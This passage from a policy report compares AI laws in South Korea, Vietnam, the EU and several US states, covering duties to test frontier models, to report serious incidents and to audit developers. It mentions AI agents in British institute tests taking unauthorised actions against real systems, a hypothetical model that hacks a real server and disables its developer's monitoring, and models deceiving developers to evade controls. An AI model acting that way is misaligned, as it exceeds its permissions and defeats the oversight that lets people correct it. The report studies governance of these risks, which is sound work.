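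The amendments passed so far deal with other matters. One, in force since 21 July, asks public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and supports people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Another, which the ministry announced in October, requires government projects to use a central hub to share the training data they create (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). Both mainly promote the use or development of AI. At the November seminar, speakers were still asking for clearer duties and better redress for victims.

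Legislators have proposed more substantial changes. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which would bring South Korea closer to the EU, where the European Commission can designate models. Another would add AI that assigns work and manages employees to the high-impact list. A third would split the labelling duty in a broadly similar way to the EU, with developers adding machine-readable marks and service companies adding visible ones.

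The government seems unlikely to support many new duties. On 6 November the strategy committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' obligations instead of adding to them. The committee made several exceptions (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). It wants a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and it left room for new laws in fields such as AI data centres. It also wants fast legislation if the misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. In September the minister responsible for the act, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that South Korea had no room to slow AI down but needed brakes that work (안, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*, 2026).

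Under the committee's principle, replacing "users" with "affected persons" could count as a clarification. But employers and banks would surely see the change as a new burden if it gave them duties that the ministry has told them they do not have.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly adopted its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced the AI provisions of a law on the digital technology industry that had been in force for two months. Aw, Pham and O'Leary (2026), in *Vietnam's AI law now in force*, describe the EU's influence as conceptual and say the law also reflects domestic priorities such as stronger state oversight and control over the country's data.

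The clearest European element is the classification of systems by risk. Vietnam's law has three levels. High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI. All others are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the authorities before a medium- or high-risk system is used. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, another EU idea, which checks them against the legal requirements. The law also prohibits some conduct, such as using AI to exploit vulnerable people.

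Vietnam's law separately defines developers, providers, deployers, users and affected people, which keeps a distinction from the EU AI Act that South Korea's law lost. If hiring software counts as high-risk, an employer that uses it has duties as a deployer, and the applicant is treated as an affected person.

Vietnam followed the EU's approach to the most capable models less closely. The main duties in its law depend on a system's risk level, not on a training compute threshold, so a developer with an extremely capable model would look first at how people will use it. This suits a country that mostly imports such models and has more control over their use than over their training.

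The statute leaves several essential matters to later decisions. The prime minister decides which systems are on the high-risk list and which of those need certification before use. The government sets the fines and the details of classification, notification and assessment. It is unclear whether the government had issued all of these rules by late 2026. Without the list, an employer cannot be sure whether its hiring software is high-risk, so the duties that depend on that classification may have little effect. If the list existed but the fines had not been set, the duties would be clear but hard to enforce.

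The Ministry of Science and Technology leads supervision. It also promotes the AI industry, as its South Korean counterpart does. Other ministries are responsible for AI in their own fields. This departs less from the European model than Vietnam's choice of the police ministry to supervise personal data, because the EU's AI Office is itself part of the European Commission. The law exempts AI used solely for defence, security or intelligence codes, so it is again weakest in regulating the state's own conduct.

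Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are used in health care, education or finance. Until then they can keep operating, unless the authorities find that a system could cause serious harm and suspend it. A hospital that installed a diagnostic system in February 2026 therefore has eighteen months to comply, while one that installed the same system in April had to comply from the start.

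## Do duties to test AI models survive copying?

Most governments that have written rules for AI ask somebody to test it, but few can act on a bad result. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU both legally requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and has an authority that can act on the results. California, New York and Illinois, which the survey left out, mainly require large developers to describe and publish their own assessments. None of these laws, including the EU's, sets a result that a model must achieve.

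### What a testing duty needs

A legal duty to test a model needs five things to have much effect:

1. Somebody whom the law binds to run the test
2. A stated kind of test
3. A standard for passing
4. Somebody outside the company who receives the result
5. A consequence if the model fails or the company never tests it

A developer that wants to know whether its model would help amateurs make a dangerous virus can run what researchers call a human uplift test, which measures what a model adds to what people could already do. For example, it could give 200 untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model. If 30 people succeed with the model and 10 without it, the model raised the success rate from 10% to 30%.

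Nobody can call a rise of 20 percentage points a pass or a fail without a limit. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the result can always set it at 25 so that the result passes, and outsiders can't object to that choice if they never see the figure.

The kind of test matters because different tests measure different properties. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to make it misbehave. A security test checks whether intruders could steal or alter the model. A developer with a duty merely to "test" its model could comply by measuring only how accurately it answers customers' questions.

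### The EU's duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the act's term for red-teaming. But there is still no official European standard for these models, so developers have much freedom in choosing methods. They may also run all the tests themselves.

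The act sets no standard for passing, but the voluntary Code of Practice partly makes up for this. A developer that signs it must explain in its safety framework how much of each systemic risk it will accept, test the model against those limits, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. The risks include loss of control over the model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the virus example, the developer could set its limit at 15 points or at 25, but it would have to write the limit down and justify it.

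Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing in only two of the 101 documents they examined. One was the Code, and the other described how Britain's AI Security Institute tests models.

The EU's AI Office can ask any developer of a general-purpose model for its test results, and companies that signed the Code report to it without being asked. The office can fine a developer or make it reduce a risk, restrict access to its model or withdraw the model. The EU's duty therefore meets four of the five needs, and the Code partly meets the fifth, a standard for passing.

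The AI Office may not yet be able to check developers' results properly. Schwab and colleagues cite research describing the office as short of resources for its task. If the office cannot repeat a developer's test, it has to rely largely on the developer's account. The Commission has promised to fund an EU capacity for evaluating models by 2027.

### California and the states that followed it

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it does not require any particular test. A large developer whose framework includes an uplift test with 200 volunteers breaks the law if it skips the test, while one whose framework relies on interviews with experts never has to run an uplift test.

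In its framework, the developer also sets the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk. The statute requires the developer to hold back a model that crosses a threshold only if the developer promised to do so in the framework.

More people can see Californian test results than European ones, because developers publish them. Researchers and journalists can compare what a company promised with what it reports, but they see only a summary, which the company can redact to protect trade secrets or security. The state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but an alarming result has no consequence under the act if the developer reports it honestly.

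Earlier bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE bill, would have gone further by making developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the disclosure of testing among the requirements that California removed after the veto of SB 1047, and New York dropped its own requirement when it adopted California's text. This was a serious loss because outsiders cannot judge a company's report that its tests "found no significant uplift" without knowing the task and the number of volunteers.

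New York and Illinois kept California's basic arrangement, though New York's demand for more detail should make vague frameworks a little riskier.

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU's Code, the commitments that companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include an assessment of a model's risks, but a developer can assess risk in many ways. The comparison is too broad to show whether a developer has to run a demanding test or tell anyone the result, so the testing duty could have been weakened as it spread.

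### Is there a binding duty in South Korea?

Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding duty to evaluate models, but their abstract correctly says that only the EU has such a duty.

In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the headings of the next two articles begin with "Obligation". Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises Article 30 as a power for the science minister to support organisations that verify or certify AI voluntarily. The article also asks companies to try to have high-impact AI certified before they provide it, which may be why the researchers counted it as a duty. But a company that doesn't try faces no penalty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the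 violations the ministry can investigate and punish, and failing to get a certificate is not among them. Park also leaves Article 30 out of his list of companies' obligations.

Article 32, which applies to systems above the training compute threshold, comes much closer to a testing duty, because a developer could hardly assess and reduce its system's risks without running tests. But the article specifies no test or passing standard, and leaves the methods to a ministerial notice.

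The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) points out that South Korea's Article 32 names the science minister as the recipient. California requires companies to report to the state only on the risks of using models internally, not on the models they release. The table compares these duties with the work of Britain's institute, which has no statutory basis.

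| | Who must test | Kind of test | Standard for passing | Who receives the result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | None in the act; the developer's own limits under the Code | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53 | Large developers, as their own frameworks require | The developer's choice | The developer's own thresholds | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million for breaking the framework or making false statements |
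| New York and Illinois | As in California | The developer's choice | The developer's own thresholds | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Operators of systems that meet the decree's tests | Risk assessment; no test named in the act | None in the act | Science minister | An order, then a fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying it |
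| Britain's AI Security Institute | Nobody; companies agree to take part | Tests of abilities, safeguards and human uplift | None | The institute, and the public if it publishes | None |

### Testing rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or checking claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. (It may be seventeen, because their table shows such a provision in Taiwan but their text reports none.) Only six of the 136 are in binding law.

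Two of those six set up institutions but don't require any testing. Another covers a check that the European Commission itself carries out on systems built on general-purpose models, and another requires audits of the impact assessments for AI in Brazil's courts. The other two are the EU's Article 55 and South Korea's Article 30. Without the Korean article, only the EU has a binding evaluation duty that applies to the company that built the model.

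Ninety of the 136 provisions involve self-assessment, while thirty allow assessment by an independent party. Some offer a choice and count in both groups. A developer knows its model best and can test it during training, but it also benefits from a good result, so it matters whether an outsider sees the evidence.

The provisions name sixteen kinds of check. Safety testing is the most common, appearing in 21 provisions, but the great majority of texts give no threshold, benchmark or result that would count as failure. Only four provisions mention testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three of these are in an assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, which also covers whether a system shows signs of deception or self-preservation. The framework binds the agencies that use AI, but not the companies that build the models.

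More provisions apply to organisations that use AI (43) than to those that provide it (40). Most countries test a system for a particular job, as Vietnam does with its conformity assessments. These tests are useful but cannot replace the developer's. A bank that checks whether a chatbot gives wrong answers about mortgages has no reason to check whether it helps people make viruses. If the bank found that it did, it could stop using the chatbot but could not retrain the underlying model.

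The survey counted rules on assessing systemic risk separately. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one such rule, but fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 46% of the provisions assign the assessment to a public authority, which already has its own results. When a company does the assessment, however, it may never share the findings with anyone outside the company.

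Few of the rules are binding, but AI companies also face some pressure to undergo checks that does not come from legislation. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI asks suppliers to have their systems checked before release and again after a major update. A company that refuses breaks no law, but it may lose the contract. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank expects qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, and a bank that ignores this guidance risks its licence. This pressure affects only companies that want to sell to the government or to a regulated bank.

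Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding duties for developers. The Brazilian and Chilean bills have stalled, and the other two had not passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that the government, which took office in March, had not supported the Chilean bill.

### How safety institutes spread from Britain

Britain announced the first government AI safety institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute grew out of a task force that had started work that summer with £100 million. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on the science of AI safety, and a network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November. France and India created institutes in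 early 2025, and Australia announced one later that year.

The summits probably helped the idea spread quickly. An institute without legal powers needs no statute, so a government could announce a new institute in time for an international meeting. The government could also use the announcement to show others that it took the subject seriously, which resembles Miller's description of copying for legitimacy.

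Several institutes have since changed their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS presents these changes as part of a political shift away from the language of safety, but both bodies still test models.

Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a body with a mandate to evaluate AI. Only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings. The British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found the 20-point rise in the virus example, it could tell the developer and perhaps publish the figure, but could not delay the model's release.

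Britain's institute had no legal powers, so other countries lost none by copying it. Their institutes may be less able to test models, though. Canada, for instance, started its institute with C$50 million over five years, far less than Britain gave its original task force.

South Korea's institute has an indirect link to enforcement. Its legal role is to research policies, standards and methods for protecting people from AI risks, but Park reports that the ministry also asked it to draft the safety guideline for Article 32. The institute therefore influences how developers assess their models, while the minister receives the results and can issue orders. This could work well if the ministry asks the institute to examine the results, though the act's low fines would still limit the effect.

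### Can agreements replace legal powers?

Defenders of the institutes can reply that the institutes already get access to models by agreement. Developers have good reasons to cooperate, because government scientists may know things about weapons that a company does not, and a favourable report reassures customers. Refusing every request might also persuade legislators to make testing compulsory.

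American practice supports this reply. In 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government had become more concerned about frontier models in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The White House briefly considered a compulsory review, but the executive order that followed in June made participation voluntary.

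The British institute has also published findings that are awkward for developers. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. In July 2026, the British institute reported nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar behaviour in their own tests that month. Voluntary testing can therefore uncover serious problems and make them public.

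It is much weaker evidence that test results change what companies do. Anthropic had already released its model when the 2024 report came out, and neither institute could have blocked the release. A company may well fix a problem that testers report privately, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether it did so, or whether it would have found the problem anyway.

Companies also decide whether to take part. Meta is not on CSIS's list of American agreements, and it also refused to sign the EU's Code. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Private evaluators also depend on companies' permission, and they report inconsistent access and testing periods of days rather than weeks. Testers would have difficulty completing a trial with 200 volunteers in a few days, so they would have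 to use quicker methods.

A government may have other powers to use against a dangerous model. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to block people who are not American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. CSIS does not link this decision to CAISI's tests. Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety rule, because they restrict who can use a model without making it safer for those who still can.

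There is a reasonable case for not giving testers enforcement powers. A developer may share less with an institute that can fine it, and scientists may prefer to work for a body that does not punish people. Another authority could still have the power to act on the institute's findings, but Britain and Canada have so far given no authority that role for frontier models.

### The need that is missing most often

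Almost no testing duty includes a standard for passing. Copying is not the main cause, since the AI Act and SB 53 have no such standard either. Such a standard would also be hard to write, because researchers disagree about how much uplift is dangerous, and a limit that suits this year's models may make little sense for next year's. Many countries already struggle to keep their aviation rules up to date, although aircraft change far more slowly than AI models.

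Compared with the EU's law, testing duties in other jurisdictions most often lack a consequence. A company can usually ignore a request to test in non-binding guidance without penalty. Binding laws also tend to be weak here. California can punish a company for breaking a promise but not for a dangerous result, and South Korea can order a correction but can back the order with only a small fine. A recipient for the results is missing less often, since South Korea names one and the American states require publication.

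Many of these countries probably never intended to create a binding duty, so perhaps few of them removed the consequence from the EU's text. Schwab and colleagues attribute the evaluation bodies' weakness to their legal mandates, not to a lack of technical skill. If they are right, a legislature could attach a consequence to test results before scientists agree on a pass mark.

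## Does the duty to report serious incidents survive?

New York and Illinois copied California's duty to report serious AI incidents, including its narrow definition of an incident, but shortened the main deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. If a thief stole a frontier model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, none of the three states would require a report until somebody was hurt. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm, but it also requires a report only after harm occurs. In their survey, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires the company behind a model to report serious incidents.

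### What the laws require

A reporting duty must specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom, and how fast. It must also specify what the recipient does with a report and who else can read it. The table compares the EU's duty for the most capable models with the American statutes, using the California text from AGORA, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

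| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four "critical safety incidents" | The same four | The same four |
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
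| To whom | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California |
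| What the recipient must do | No set procedure for these models | Review reports; publish yearly totals from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The same, from 2029 |
| Secrecy | Authorities must protect confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |

The EU's fixed deadlines for these models come from the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signed it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta, which refused to sign, has to report only "without undue delay".

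Under the American laws, when the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds suspicious records on 1 March 2027, has good reason by 3 March to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms it on 20 March. In Illinois, the report is due on 6 March. California counts from the day the developer "discovers" the incident, so a developer that treats confirmation as discovery could wait until 4 April. New York allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, so a developer might argue for the later date. Illinois kept only the reasonable belief, which removes the doubt about which date applies.

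The states' forms are almost identical. Each requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Illinois also repeated the other two laws' enforcement gap, so only a large developer risks a penalty for failing to report.

All three states exempt the reports from public disclosure, although KPMG's comparison shows no such exemption in New York. All three also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's, if the state has approved it. The federal rule does not have to require reports to the state, so a state office could not learn of incidents even though every developer complied with the law.

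### Which harms count

California's four critical safety incidents are:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

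Only the fourth part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, so the definition limits that rule too. If a terrorist group stole a model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not trigger the rule, however urgent the danger. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have five days to report the theft.

The definitions differ just as much for harm to a single person. Suppose a user dies by suicide after a chatbot has encouraged the idea for weeks. The EU counts a death as a serious incident if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly", so a developer that signed the Code would have ten days to report it once a link seemed reasonably likely. In the American states, the developer would probably not have to report the death, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below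 the catastrophe threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

New York gave up a broader definition when it adopted California's text. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the earlier version tied incidents to a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Despite this high threshold, the definition was broader because it also covered events that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of such harm, including the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. The negotiations of late 2025 replaced this definition but kept the bill's 72-hour deadline, and Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

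One likely reason is that a short deadline is a small burden on companies if few events qualify. The definition determines how many reports they must file and how much they must reveal, so they have more reason to oppose a broad definition than a short deadline. The 72-hour deadline was also familiar from the GDPR and California's vetoed SB 1047.

The EU's definition is also hard to copy because it includes breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a phrase that refers to a large body of European legislation and case law. A country that copied the definition would have to substitute its own rights laws, and if it had few, that part of the definition would cover little. Even inside the EU, an engineer with a few days to file a report may struggle to judge whether a model's behaviour infringed such an obligation.

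### A hacking test that goes wrong

Suppose a developer gives its newest model a hacking exercise. The model goes outside the exercise, breaks into a real company's server and reads some technical files. Nobody is hurt, the files contain no personal data, and the model does not hide what it is doing. The developer notices the break-in the next day. It sells the model in all the jurisdictions discussed below.

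| Law | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act alone | Probably not | The break-in caused none of the listed harms |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to the AI Office within five days, if the breach is serious | The five-day deadline covers cyberattacks involving the model |
| California | No | Nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive its developer |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | No | They use California's definition |
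| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | The act has no channel for incident reports |

If the model had switched off the developer's monitoring to hide the break-in, the answers under American law could change. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because the exercise was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. But the developer would first have to decide that the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a cautious lawyer could easily advise that one small break-in did not show this.

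The company that owned the server might have to report the attack under ordinary cybersecurity law. In the EU, for example, operators of important services must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. But the company would see only an intrusion and might never learn that an AI model was responsible.

The unauthorised actions by AI agents at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 are a real example. AISI was testing whether models could carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). According to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the nineteen unauthorised actions came from 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. The attacks on real people and organisations failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. The agents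 used models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*).

AISI published its account by choice, and the frontier laws then in force probably did not require a report. The EU and California put the duty to report on developers, not on outside testers. The attacks had also failed, so they may not have amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. California's deception clause would not clearly apply either, because it concerns a developer's own controls and these agents were running on AISI's systems.

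### Near misses and repeated small incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, compared SB 53 with the EU's act and Code to see which incidents those rules might miss. They mainly asked when an incident should lead to an international response. They drew up eight criteria from AI law and from fields such as nuclear safety and finance, and tried them on ten documented cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted an international response, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no action.

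Gomez and colleagues found that rules requiring a report only after confirmed harm suit developers badly. A developer can see that its model gave someone expert help with a biological weapon, but it usually cannot see what that person did next. The police might later discover an attack without knowing about the conversation. A report made after the harm also comes too late to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose immediate reporting of three events: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of the weights of a dangerous model, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

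The EU's Code mentions near misses but has no separate, fast process for reporting them. A developer might describe one in an update on a serious incident, or in the final report up to 60 days after resolving the incident. Otherwise, the AI Office may learn of the near miss when the developer revises its safety framework or its report on the model. The developer decides whether the near miss is important enough to require a revision, and has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

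Gomez and colleagues also say that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses. This is slightly too strong, because the law's deception clause requires no injury or damage. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring, that would be a near miss in the ordinary sense. The clause is very narrow, but it gives California and the states that copied it one duty that can apply before harm occurs.

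Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a rule for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. In one of the ten cases, thousands of people separately used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A developer that judged each image separately might find no serious incident, although the total harm was large. Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. The cause could be a common model or dataset, similar behaviour in different models, or the same attacker.

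Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small office with paperwork or discourage testing. But a legislature can still require reports of some near misses, rather than only confirmed harm. The GDPR requires companies to report a data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, so a company may have to report stolen bank details before anyone misuses them. European regulators receive hundreds of these reports a day. New York and Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, but without the GDPR's focus on risk.

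### Reporting duties in the survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues found that reporting rules were the most common gap among the four areas they studied. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. France and Germany have no such duty in their national law, but EU law applies there directly.

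The other jurisdictions have 27 provisions in total, many of which are recommendations or plans. Schwab and colleagues checked each for a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen set no consequence, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours.

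The paper argues that a duty missing any of the four elements cannot be enforced, and that a duty without a fixed period has "no point at which it can be breached". That goes too far. A missing deadline weakens a duty, but the AI Office could still fine a developer whose report was clearly not "without undue delay".

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its computing threshold to monitor and respond to safety accidents, but creates no channel for reporting them. The closest equivalent is a voluntary guideline under which banks and other financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider system has occurred or "may occur". The guideline covers near misses more clearly than the EU's Code, but it applies to only one industry and carries no penalty. In August 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for developers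 above the threshold, which might fill part of the gap. Vietnam, which the survey left out, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents, though its statute leaves the detailed procedure to the government.

India, Israel and South Korea mostly send reports of AI incidents through channels built for other purposes, such as cybersecurity or money laundering. This saves time because the recipient already has staff and knows the companies. But these channels usually keep their original criteria for what must be reported. If an AI system gives dangerous medical advice without leaking data, interrupting a service or moving suspicious money, it may trigger none of these duties. Israel partly avoided the problem by telling financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

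No jurisdiction in the survey has a body whose job is to combine reports from different developers. Suppose the same weakness in four companies' models lets users extract instructions for attacking water systems. Each company sees a few failed attempts and regards them as minor. Only someone who received all four accounts would recognise a common problem. Schwab also co-wrote the study by Gomez and colleagues, so their agreement on this gap is not fully independent. However, the statutes themselves show that the American laws do not clearly fill it either.

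### What a working recipient does

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

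The American aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA, which could not punish them, began running the system in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the person for details, then remove anything that identifies the person. They send urgent warnings to those who can fix a hazard, and put anonymous reports in a public database.

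To encourage reporting, the FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which have separate, compulsory reporting rules. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can show that a mistake happens but not how often.

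The American state offices have much less to do. They must review developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but they do not have to investigate incidents or warn other developers. A company could therefore report a dangerous flaw while its competitors continued to release models with the same flaw. The EU is stricter about high-risk uses of AI, where a national authority must act within seven days of a report. It sets no such deadline for the AI Office when it receives reports about the most capable models.

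Illinois also sends every incident report to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. This makes it harder for officials to ignore a serious violation, but it may lead companies to describe incidents as cautiously as possible. India's AI guidelines instead propose a national incident database with no threat of penalty. Aviation uses both methods, with compulsory reports for accidents and protected ones for near misses.

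A NASA-style system would be harder to run for frontier AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so an account of an unusual model failure might identify the company even without its name. Whoever receives the reports would also need analysts who understand the models. Protected reports from individual employees and outside testers might work better than reports from companies alone. The three states already let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, though their offices do not have to read those reports.

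California's first official totals are due from January 2027. They will be anonymous and combined, so Gomez and colleagues expect them to be of limited use for finding patterns. The more demanding test in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national systems, is whether a government has published records of how it received or handled specific incidents. For now, public databases offer a rough substitute. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it relies largely on news coverage, so it would miss most failures that developers discovered and did not disclose.

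## Do outside audits and inspection powers survive?

From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. California and New York considered the same requirement and dropped it. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties, not whether its models are safe. The act gives the state no right to see the unredacted report. In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, but it has had these powers only since August 2026.

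### What an audit can check

People use "audit" for several different checks. Suppose the developer in the earlier virus example promises in its framework to run the uplift test with 200 volunteers.

- A compliance audit finds out whether the developer ran the test as promised and described the result honestly. The auditor needs the full framework, the test records and interviews with staff, but does not have to use the model.
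- In an independent evaluation, outsiders test the model themselves, perhaps by repeating the trial. They need access to the model, often with its safeguards turned off, and enough time to recruit volunteers.
- In an inspection, a public authority uses a legal power to demand the records or examine the model. The developer cannot lawfully refuse, and does not choose who does the checking.

A developer whose framework promises only interviews with experts can pass a compliance audit even if nobody has found out how much its model helps amateurs.

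*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors combine the first two checks by verifying a company's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. They would need information that companies rarely publish, such as the inner workings of models, details of training, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release if staff use it carelessly or someone steals it.

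An audit is less trustworthy the more the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second requires more internal access and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

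Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies or plan to, so they could gain from more demand for audits. But they are frank about how little current assessments can establish.

### The audit clause in American bills

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required annual audits from January 2026. An earlier committee proposal would have started them in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. The governor vetoed the bill, and its successor, SB 53, at first had no audit requirement.

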